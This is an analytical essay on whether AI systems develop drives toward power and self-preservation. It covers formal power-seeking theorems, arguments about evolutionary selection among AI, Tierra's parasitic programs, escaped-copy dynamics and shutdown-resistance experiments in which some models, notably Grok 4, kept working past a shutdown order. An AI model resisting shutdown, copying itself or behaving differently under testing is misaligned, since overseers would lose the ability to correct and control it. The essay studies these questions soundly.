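"Power" here means roughly the reward an agent could get from a state if it acted as well as possible, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has no choice of outcome. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With three outcomes, it is 3/4. Power in this sense means having options, and need not involve control over people.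 Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

The result for shutdown assumes that the world has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe completely, and that the agent follows an optimal policy and is far-sighted. If the robot in the hallway cared only about its next step, it would compare the shutdown state with the lobby, and each would be better in half of the cases. "Most" means most of the ways to shuffle the rewards, with each counted equally, but real designers choose rewards for a purpose and could in principle give shutdown the highest reward.

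The number of shutdown states also matters. Suppose the robot can do nine different jobs in the rooms, and after each one its owner switches it off for good. There are now 13 possible endings: three in which it stays on for ever, one in which it shuts down immediately, and nine in which it shuts down after a job. If each is equally likely to have the highest reward, the robot will refuse immediate shutdown 12 times in 13, but it will still end up off 10 times in 13. As we would expect of a borrowed drive, the theorem gives the robot a reason to avoid shutdown before it has finished, but no general reason to exist for ever.

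### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence thesis with decision theory and reaches a less alarming result. He asks what a superintelligent agent, Sia, is likely to choose if we know nothing about her desires. He treats how much each possible outcome would satisfy her as an independent random number, with the same average for every outcome.

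In any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, so if her only options are to live and to die, she has an even chance of choosing to live. With *n* options, her chance of choosing any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, as long as her desires can distinguish each option's outcomes from those of the others. With three options, each has at least a 25% chance.

Gallow does find some biases, including one towards acts with predictable results when Sia has three or more options. The expected value of an act that could lead to many different worlds is an average over all of them, so it is usually middling. A predictable act is more often very good or very bad by her standards, and she tends to choose the very good ones. But protecting her life might make the future less predictable, so this bias doesn't clearly favour survival.

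In many decisions, she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*. If she keeps her desires, she will pick whichever she likes better. If she changes them, her new self will pick *a*. She may also care about the change itself, so she has three outcomes to compare: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones. If the values of all three come from the same random distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, and she keeps her desires two times in three.

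For a similar reason, Sia favours choices that lead to further choices. If she can take the first of ten prizes now or wait to pick from the other nine, she will take the first only about one time in ten. But this preference can lead her to risk death. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. All but one of her possible plans start with a round of roulette, so, other things being equal, a Sia who picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play.

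Gallow's disagreement with Turner and colleagues is smaller than it looks. If we put Sia in the hallway, she has one ending behind the shutdown door and three behind the other, so she too will stay on three times in four. Turner and colleagues consider worlds in which shutdown closes off options and survival keeps them open. Gallow shows that survival loses this advantage when the decision has a different structure. We don't know how often a real AI's decisions would resemble the hallway.

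Gallow also argues, without relying on random desires, that something can be worth having but not worth pursuing. A billion pounds would help with most people's projects, but few people try to become billionaires, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. If Sia's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring resources would only delay the delivery. Sienicki and Sienicki make the point more formally. If an agent gives up nothing to get extra options, those options cannot lower the best result it can achieve, but acquiring real resources takes time and effort, and other people may object when a machine takes them.

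Clark replies that the case for self-protection doesn't have to assume random desires. If an agent needs to operate for some time to achieve its goal, then by definition it achieves the goal less fully if it is shut down before that time is up. He concedes that this shows the agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown but not how strong the incentive is, so it does not predict what the agent will do.

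This reply seems right about most goals that anyone would give a machine. Random desires include many that no customer would pay for, such as a wish to be off on a sunny day, and these help to even out the odds in Gallow's calculation. A robot sent to fetch coffee is more likely to avoid a truck than to walk under it. But the customer usually needs the coffee rather than that particular robot, so if a replacement or backup exists, the robot may have no reason to protect itself. Gallow's result therefore refutes the claim that we should expect self-preservation from a machine whose goals are completely unknown. For a machine with a known task, we have to work out how much its survival would help with that task.

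### Optimisation in the real world

Turner's agents and Gallow's Sia can compare every outcome without effort. Heylighen objects that nothing in the real world can do this. His example is chess, which has about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns per game, giving 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a language model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ different forms. Outside such well-defined settings, there is no limit to what might happen next.

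Heylighen's objection is a version of the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that could turn out to matter. Organisms avoid it because their values make them notice what is relevant and ignore almost everything else. A machine with a single goal, he argues, would have no such guidance. If it tried to eliminate all obstacles to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, then every possible defence and how the defences interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but introduces rust. Heylighen concludes that machines cannot in practice converge on power and self-preservation, because none could carry out the optimisation that the thesis assumes.

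Chess is a good test of this argument. Chess programs play far above the human level without searching every possible sequence of moves. They look ahead along promising lines and quickly estimate how good each resulting position is. By Heylighen's numbers, an exhaustive search would take about 10⁷² years at a billion sequences per second. That rules out perfect play by brute force, but it has no bearing on whether a machine can play better than any person. Heylighen himself notes that more computing power greatly improves chess play.

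Self-protection doesn't require a complete list of obstacles either. A robot can notice that it can't deliver coffee with its power off, just as it can look out for trucks without anticipating meteorites.

Heylighen answers the chess example by pointing out that the rules of chess are fixed. Societies, markets and the weather depend on information that nobody has, so more reasoning soon brings diminishing returns. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could foresee all its opponents' moves, or carry out an elaborate plan for world domination without mishap. But the people who could switch it off face the same uncertainty, and some forms of self-protection are simple, such as saving a copy on another machine.

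He also objects that intelligence and values cannot be separated. Evolution shaped knowledge and values together, and language models learn both from the same texts. He is right that an agent must judge intermediate steps, because it cannot follow every path to the end. A chess program does this by estimating the value of a position. But its estimates all serve the single goal of winning and take no account of kindness or fairness. Intelligence therefore requires judging what is relevant, but these judgements need not resemble human values, so the orthogonality thesis still holds as a claim about what is possible.

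Heylighen's case is stronger for language models. He suggests that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will discuss machinery and materials. It will not propose feeding people into the factory, he says, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step, except perhaps the many commentaries on Bostrom's story. This is a good reason to expect present models to be unlike the paperclip maximiser when they answer ordinary requests. However, further training can make other steps plausible. Heylighen advises against forcing a language model to maximise one measure, because it would become less flexible and would look for loopholes. His warning implies that the attempt could at least partly succeed.

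### Instincts and the work they do

Heylighen, LeCun and Boudry emphasise that AI did not evolve as animals did and so lacks their survival instinct. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept this premise in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but think it offers little comfort. They imagine an AI that steers a robot across a street to fetch coffee. It will not drive the robot in front of a truck, because a smashed robot can't bring coffee back. They argue that a survival instinct is one way to stay alive while pursuing other goals, and that a machine has to survive too but can do so by planning. They think the danger comes from self-protective behaviour, whether or not an instinct drives it, just as a chess program can crush an opponent without feeling competitive.

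A machine can protect itself without a survival instinct if it plans ahead and needs to keep running to finish its task. But instinct and planning lead to different behaviour. Fear of traffic keeps a person out of the road whether or not they have plans that an injury would disrupt, and it works faster than thought. A machine that relies on planning will protect itself only from dangers it understands, and only while it has something left to do. An engineer can remove its reason for self-protection by changing the task or providing a replacement, but neither would stop a frightened animal from protecting itself.

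A trained machine might not keep to this pattern. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies will train AI on increasingly hard problems, such as curing cancer or ageing, which probably require it to persist through setbacks, design its own experiments and revise its plans. They expect this training to make AI tenacious, whether or not it feels determined. They compare it to human evolution, which gave people a separate desire for hot meals instead of leaving them to work out that food would help them have descendants.

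If training works in the same way, a machine that at first protected itself only as a means could come to do so for its own sake. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks, and interruptions always prevent it from finishing, training might strengthen a general tendency to avoid interruption. The model might keep this tendency even when its task was complete or another system could take over. We could then no longer predict its behaviour by calculating how much its survival would help it achieve its goal. The argument from usefulness doesn't imply that training has this effect, so experiments would have to test it.

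### Ideal agents and trained ones

The agents in these proofs have a fixed goal and always choose the best means to it. Training doesn't guarantee either property. When developers reward a model's successful attempts, they make similar behaviour more likely in future. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, this doesn't establish that the model seeks reward when people use it. It may have learned habits that happened to earn reward, and those habits may have different results in a new situation.

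Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli therefore dropped the assumption of optimality in a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which covers decision-making from optimal to random. They found that the tendency to seek power depends on whether a decision-maker is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its objective can redirect it towards different outcomes.

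The robot in the hallway need not choose optimally for the result to hold. Suppose it picks at random between the two endings with the highest rewards. Averaged over all 24 orders, it still chooses shutdown only a quarter of the time, because this rule treats all four endings alike. A robot that chose between the doors by tossing a coin would shut down half the time whatever its rewards were, but it would be useless because nobody could redirect it. Developers want systems they can direct to many different tasks, and the theorem applies to such systems. However, it concerns most possible objectives, and developers do not choose objectives at random.

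Clark also describes a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about learned goals. Many different goals would have led to the same good behaviour in training, so training does not determine which one an agent learns. Krakovna and Kramár argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is more realistic about training than the original theorem, but they still assume that the agent acquires a goal and reasons about how to achieve it.

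Another assumption is that an agent's preferences are consistent enough for a single number to represent how good each outcome is. Clark's conditions for this include that the agent can compare any two outcomes, and that if it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it also prefers *x* to *z*. His argument would not apply to an agent that broke these conditions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed breaking one of them on purpose, by training agents that have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. Such an agent could still care how well it did its job in the meantime, but would have no reason to give anything up to delay the shutdown. If this works, whether a capable goal-seeker protects itself depends on what kind of preferences it has.

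Language models don't fit the ideal conditions well, since their apparent preferences often change with the prompt. But Russell's robot could resist shutdown without being an ideal agent. It would have to recognise that shutdown would stop it from getting the coffee, have some way to prevent this, and give more weight to the coffee than to any instruction to allow shutdown. An inconsistent agent can meet those conditions on one occasion and not on the next. The proofs therefore help explain why machines with very different goals could protect themselves, but they don't predict how often any particular model will do so. In the experiments Chin reviews, the frequency varied greatly between models from different companies, which he attributes to differences in training.

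## The view that selection will give AI the drive

Developers build on the models that perform well and drop others, customers pay for some and ignore the rest, and competitors imitate whatever sells. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that this is already a form of natural selection, and that it is likely to favour AI systems that secure their own survival and spread. On this view, systems that happen to behave in ways that keep them in use become more common, even if nobody gives them a drive to persist and expand and they never work out that survival is useful.

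In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich note that many such early predictions assumed that evolution climbs towards perfection, with machines as the next step. They credit Hendrycks with using a precise definition of natural selection instead, but reject his conclusion.

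### Competition between developers

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often to the detriment of others, whether or not the system has any intentions. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so is a program that takes over someone's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts AI systems as selfish if they help people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand.

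Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, designs and training data. Some systems also spread more than others, perhaps because they are cheaper or more accurate, or because they are harder to get rid of. If a business can easily switch off one AI but depends on another for its daily running, the second is more likely to survive and serve as the basis for later versions.

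An AI told never to break the law also has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will sometimes lose business to the other. Hendrycks thinks competition has been eroding safety in this way for decades. People could inspect the rules that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed in 1997. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and began beating typical human players within two hours, was much harder to understand. Developers discover some of their language models' abilities only after release. This history shows that developers will give up understanding for performance, but not that their systems have become more inclined to preserve themselves, since AlphaZero had no more tendency to avoid being switched off than Deep Blue did.

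Selection sometimes favours helping others, but Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people. Trading favours requires having something to offer, and a far more capable AI might need nothing from us. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to humans. Two identical copies of a program have a relatedness (*r*) of 1 in Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, so selection would favour a copy that let itself be deleted whenever this led to more than one extra copy elsewhere.

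Hendrycks accepts that selfishness in his sense need not mean self-preservation. An agent might spread its information better by giving up resources to varied offspring, or by sacrificing itself for similar agents. He also thinks a paperclip maximiser would do badly against rivals that did not put paperclips first. Bostrom expects agents with different goals to need the same means, whereas Hendrycks expects competition to change the goals themselves. If AI systems could edit their own values, those that valued their own spread above everything else would tend to displace the rest.

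### Domestication

Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Because people often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, many breeds became gentle and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. These include how accurately individuals reproduce, whether small changes tend to have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but don't vary. AI is an atypical case because companies borrow ideas from one another, which tangles the lines of descent,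 and because engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch instead of making small changes.

The most important difference, they argue, is that intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers choose many of the changes, and people decide which systems to release, copy or abandon. Even if the changes were random, those decisions would let people breed for the traits they wanted.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Animals that escape this control go feral, and house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI thoroughly domesticated by this standard, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could likewise breed AI to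 kill.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he defines it broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when no intelligent agent does the selecting. Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix, where he argues that competition leaves developers with little real choice, so a company that selects whatever keeps it in business is only carrying out the market's selection.

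If market competition selects among AI systems, the outcome depends on what the market rewards. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made flying safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But plane crashes are easy to notice, and customers could mistake an AI system's tendency to resist removal for ordinary reliability.

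A simple calculation shows how much noticing matters. Suppose that customers keep 80% of ordinary AI systems from one round of products to the next, but 95% of those that are hard to remove, and that developers model new systems on whatever remains in use. Developers also detect and withdraw a fraction *d* of the hard-to-remove systems. That trait then spreads only if

0.95 × (1 − *d*) > 0.80,

which means that *d* must be below about 16%. If developers caught only 5%, the odds of finding the trait would grow by about 13% per round, and it would go from one system in a hundred to half of them in about 38 rounds. Developers don't have to catch every case, but they do have to catch enough to cancel out the advantage.

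Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that nobody fully understands how modern AI works, but deny that this makes selection blind. For most of history, breeders knew nothing about genes, and some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Breeders can therefore select deliberately without being well informed. They can also get a dangerous trait they never wanted, and may not find out until it does harm.

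### Breeders and ecosystems

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels take a more worried view of the same biology in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026). They call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, whatever spreads best in an open environment becomes common, and human control weakens. They argue that the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

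According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the three researchers think that evolvable AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Their example is the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects.

The breeder scenario is much the same as domestication. Both sides agree that evolution without human control would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is. Müller and colleagues point to automated searches for better prompts and models, and to agents that improve themselves. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet*, answers that people still decide what counts as better. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, keeps variants largely according to their scores on tests that people chose.

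Boudry repeated his case in a comment in PNAS, calling the paper's view of how close we are to danger "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoked the precautionary principle in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026). They argued that uncertainty about timing does not justify delay if the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. This is a reason to take precautions, but not evidence that the danger is close. They also found it alarming that their own "intuition" agreed with Hendrycks's. It is odd to rely on that agreement when they call the threat too grave to leave to intuition in the reply's full title.

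### Many human selectors

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can download, change and redistribute them. Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, argue that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select a model for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that get past security filters.

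Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, even if nobody coordinates it. Thousands of farmers bred medieval crops and dogs without coordination, and their different tastes led them to breed the animals for different traits. He therefore thinks having many selectors makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. If criminals breed a harmful model, the harm comes from their intentions, just as tobacco companies are responsible for designing addictive cigarettes.

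Users' preferences cancel out only where they differ. A bank, a teenager and a criminal want different things from AI, but all three may keep the system that is hardest to replace. Nobody has to intend this result. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for what happens when people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. Much of users' selection of AI is probably unconscious in the same way.

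But a trait that gets something kept is not necessarily a drive. Cocker spaniels spread partly because people find their floppy ears cute. Boudry and Friederich note that one could describe the spaniel's genes as manipulating breeders, but the description adds nothing, because the ears don't do anything to secure the dog's future. A charming chatbot might spread in the same way without ever acting to prevent its deletion. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness covers both the chatbot's charm and the behaviour of a system that copies itself to avoid deletion. It is easier to show that selection will favour selfishness in this broad sense than that it will produce a drive to persist.

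### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait makes the organism's reproduction harder to control. Müller and colleagues think AI is different because developers breed it for intelligence, the trait that gives people control over other species. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think continued selection for intelligence will make AI more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape.

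Boudry again cites chess programs, which have not become harder to control despite decades of selection for skill. But developers now select for general ability, which, unlike chess skill, includes knowledge of people, computer networks and tests. Boudry also thinks a desire for self-preservation has to come from either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. But a model might also learn it from human writing, or protect itself as a means to a goal.

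If the orthogonality thesis is right, greater intelligence need not make an AI want to escape, so it is easier to defend the claim that a smarter system is more able to escape than the claim that it is more likely to. But if a system already had even a slight tendency to protect itself, greater intelligence would make it more dangerous. Developers who select for intelligence therefore have less room for error in the other traits they select for.

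AI developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, as breeders judge animals. Müller and colleagues point out that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 cases, a test of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

A system might also behave well only while someone is testing it. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Selection could produce selfishness only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and responding.

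This is a good objection to the idea that the drive originates in deception. But if a weak tendency came from somewhere else, such as human writing, selection could preserve the versions that tests don't detect. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models tend to protect themselves, and developers find and discard 90 of them. The share with the tendency falls from 10% to about 1%, so domestication has largely worked. But the tests missed the other ten, and may miss them again if repeated.

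### Imperfect containment

The same problem would be worse if AI systems were copying themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues compare attempts to contain them to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Any containment measure that wasn't completely effective would select for the ability to evade it.

Suppose a clean-up program deletes 99% of ordinary copies in each round but only 50% of a rare resistant variant. If both kinds regrow equally fast between rounds, the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies grows fiftyfold each round. A variant that began as one copy in a million would outnumber the ordinary kind after four rounds, provided it had not been wiped out.

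Boudry agrees, and compares the situation to Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who splits an enchanted broom with an axe and gets two brooms. He expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or on purpose. But he thinks the likely result is a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a real catastrophe. Well-behaved AI would help hunt down the feral kind, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

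The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but most don't evolve at all, as Boudry himself says in his paper with Friederich. Boudry also mentions an exception to the rule about extinction, since early humans wiped out several species of large animals. He replies that those animals were far less intelligent than humans, whereas feral AI would face other AI. That reply depends on the defending AI being at least roughly as capable as the feral systems and staying under human control.

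Feral AI would at first differ from a wild animal. A reader of Boudry's post pointed out that feral dogs, unlike wolves, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they have inherited traits that breeders selected. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise keep many of its habits after escaping. Selection would tend to remove those habits only if they reduced the number of copies the AI made. Domestication can also make a species less fit for life in the wild, though *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, stresses that many domesticated species have returned to it.

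Müller and colleagues conclude that people must keep complete, central control of AI reproduction. No system of control is perfect, so their argument suggests that this one would eventually fail. But preventing escape has an important advantage over cleaning up afterwards, because a resistant variant is much more likely to exist among a billion copies than among ten.

### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray took this danger seriously when he created Tierra, the best-known experiment on evolution among self-copying programs. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray explains that programs evolving directly on real computers might be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. He therefore ran them on a simulated computer, so that to the real computer they were only data.

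The simulated computer had room for 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a single program, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and did nothing but copy itself:

1. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, and subtracted one position from the other to calculate its length.
2. It reserved a block of memory of that length.
3. It ran its copying routine, which copied its instructions into the new block one at a time.
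4. It released the copy, which got a processor of its own, and then started on the next one.

The simulator flipped bits at random, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When the memory was about 80% full, a part of the system that Ray called the reaper began to remove programs, generally starting with the oldest, though it removed those that made many errors sooner. The ancestor's descendants filled the available space with about 375 programs, and from then on they had to compete for it.

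Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and the end of its whole program with 1110, so flipping one bit could turn the first into the second. A program with this mutation measured its length only up to the start of its copying routine, getting 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked that routine.

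These short programs could not reproduce alone. But Ray's rules let any program read and run its neighbours' code, though not overwrite it, so a short program could act as a parasite by finding and using the copying routine in a nearby host. It had fewer instructions to copy, so it could reproduce faster than its host. If parasites became too common, hosts became scarce and many parasites failed to find one.

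Some hosts then evolved resistance. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant 79-instruction programs, it reproduced a little and died out, though it could coexist indefinitely with the original ancestor. An account in the archive of Ars Electronica, an arts and technology festival, explains one form of resistance. The ancestor measured itself once and stored the result, whereas resistant hosts discarded their size and position after each copy and measured themselves again. A parasite that ran their code lost its own measurements and could no longer copy itself. The extra measuring slowed the hosts down but was worthwhile while parasites were common. A 51-instruction parasite later got round the resistance.

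Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite borrowed their copying routine, they took control of its processor and made it produce copies of them instead. This drove the parasites to extinction. Some of the hyper-parasites' descendants could reproduce only in groups, by using one another's code, and cheats then invaded the groups. The University of Delaware Messenger reported that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

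Ray designed much of this world. He wrote the ancestor, caused the mutations, arranged for programs to die and let them run one another's code. Almost any mutation breaks an ordinary program, so he created a language of only 32 instructions that could tolerate random changes. He could also decide whether selection favoured small programs by changing how much processing time programs of different sizes received. But he did not design the parasites, the resistant hosts, the hyper-parasites or the cheats, or reward any program for behaving in those ways.

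Tierra therefore strongly supports the claim that unsupervised copying leads to exploitation, even among programs with no intelligence. It is weaker evidence that selection creates a drive to persist, because the ancestor already had the tendency to copy itself. Ray also protected every living program from being overwritten, so none had to evolve a defence of its own code. Resistance protected the hosts' share of the memory, since parasites harmed them only by competing for space. The self-copying strings of bytes in the 2024 experiments had no such defence, but even the one in Tierra is far from a bacterium's ability to sense danger and move away.

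AI might not need a specially designed language to evolve. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a suggestion by Müller and colleagues that a language model could work out what it needs to replicate and survive, then find suitable code and add it. These changes would be far more likely to work than random ones. They would also be deliberate, and Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI directing its own evolution would not be subject to blind selection. That is true of choices it made freely, but if several such systems were competing, they might have as little freedom as Hendrycks thinks companies have now.

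### What AI systems pass on

For selection to give AI a drive like an animal's, copying would have to continue without people choosing the copies, the copies would have to inherit whatever had helped their predecessors spread, and there would have to be enough generations for small advantages to add up. Whether AI meets these conditions depends on which part of it is being copied:

| What people or agents copy | How it changes | Who usually decides what spreads |
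|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or merging two models | The developer, or anyone who downloads an open model |
| Adapters, small sets of extra weights | Training for a particular task | Developers and users who share them |
| Prompts and stored memories | Rewriting by people or agents | Users and operators, and sometimes the agent |
| Tools and surrounding code | Editing by people or agents | Developers, often with automated tests |
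| Training data and methods | Research and imitation | Developers and their competitors |

An agent succeeds or fails as a whole, but its parts aren't always copied together. Suppose an agent avoids shutdown because of a note in its stored memories. If its developer copies only the weights, the new agent will not inherit the behaviour. If the original agent passes the note to other agents, they may acquire the behaviour even if they run on different models.

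A piece of text could even evolve by itself. For example, a note might persuade agents to post it where other agents will read it. Some agents might reword the note as they passed it on, and the more persuasive versions would spread further. The models would not need any drive of their own, and the note might harm them by getting them withdrawn. The note would be like a Tierra parasite, which had no copying routine but reproduced by running another program's.

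Text can also evolve much faster than weights. If a company released a new model every six months, 38 rounds of selection would take 19 years. If agents rewrote and shared their prompts once an hour, 38 rounds would take less than two days. Hendrycks's prediction of millions of AI generations in a human lifetime is therefore more plausible for prompts and memories than for large models, at least while training takes months. But a prompt can only use abilities the model already has.

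People still make most decisions about what to copy, directly or through tests they have designed. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, some by exploiting security flaws. They accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but argue that the behaviour makes an ecosystem scenario possible. However, copying is only one of the conditions for evolution, and identical copies that never change cannot evolve.

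Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check for all the conditions together. Regulators would ask whether an AI system can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over, and whether it has ways of varying them. They would also ask what determines which variants last and what access the system has to the outside world. To show why this is urgent, Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, which lets an agent revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run.

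They write that the question for regulators should be "Can this system become a lineage?" They would require developers of powerful agents to record the descent of everything that passes from one version to the next, and would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.

These rules are clear, but most are prohibitions rather than measurements. A number from epidemiology might help. Let *R* be the average number of further copies that each copy starts without human approval. The population tends to grow if *R* is above 1. Below 1, it eventually dies out, after producing an average of *R*/(1 − *R*) further copies for each original. A thousand escaped copies would produce about 1,000 more if *R* were 0.5, but about 9,000 if it were 0.9. Each new copy is another chance for a variant with an *R* above 1 to appear, so a safe limit would have to be well below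 1.

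## What current AI systems do when their continuation is at stake

Limits on copying matter most if AI systems act to keep themselves running. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by telling language-model agents that someone is about to stop, replace or restrict them, and counting how often the agents interfere. Many do, at least sometimes. The reason is harder to establish, because an agent may behave the same way whether it is trying to finish its work, acting out a science-fiction story, or trying to stay in existence for its own sake.

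### Four explanations

An agent may treat staying on as a means to its task, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect. It may imitate the people and fictional machines in the texts it learned from. It may have misread its instructions, or received instructions that conflict. Or it may have a standing preference to continue, whatever its task and however people describe the situation. Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing one feature of a test at a time:

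| Explanation | Resistance should fall if | Resistance should persist if |
|---|---|---|
| A means to the task | The agent has finished, or another system can take over | The prompt describes shutdown as routine |
| Imitation of human text | The prompt suggests a different role or story | Another character is in danger instead of the agent |
| Misread or conflicting instructions | The user explains that shutdown comes first and how to comply | Shutdown becomes less final |
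| A standing preference to continue | The agent has less to lose | The agent has no task and clear instructions |

More than one explanation can be true. A model could learn a standing preference by imitating human writing, since imitation explains where a behaviour comes from, not how widely it holds. To tell a role from a drive, we have to check whether the behaviour continues when the model's role changes.

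### Unfinished work and unclear instructions

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

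Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had been told to solve the problems and nobody had told them to accept shutdown. When Palisade told them to allow shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Palisade then added that the order applied even if shutdown interrupted the work, which lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

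Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, thought the instructions were still unclear, because a model had to ask for another problem to accept shutdown and some models didn't realise this. The team told three models that shutdown came first and that they should keep asking for problems. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared completely, even when the team added that a more capable system would replace the model.

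In another version, the team asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of resistance in this version was below about 0.3%. We would expect this if survival was only a means to finishing the problems, and it counts against a strong standing preference for survival, at least in this setting.

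Palisade's paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, also attributes the resistance to unfinished work rather than a survival instinct, so the dispute over its tests is narrower than it may seem. The remaining question is whether a model that stops resisting after a clearer instruction had been reasoning about survival as a means of finishing its task. It might have misunderstood what its user wanted. Gemini's written reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle. But the model might also have understood that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, and then given the new instruction more weight than the problems. In that case, similar behaviour could return whenever a developer failed to foresee a conflict.

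Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single task in which resisting did no serious harm, especially because one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after Palisade told models to allow shutdown. He sees the results for most other models as evidence against widespread resistance.

### Models facing replacement

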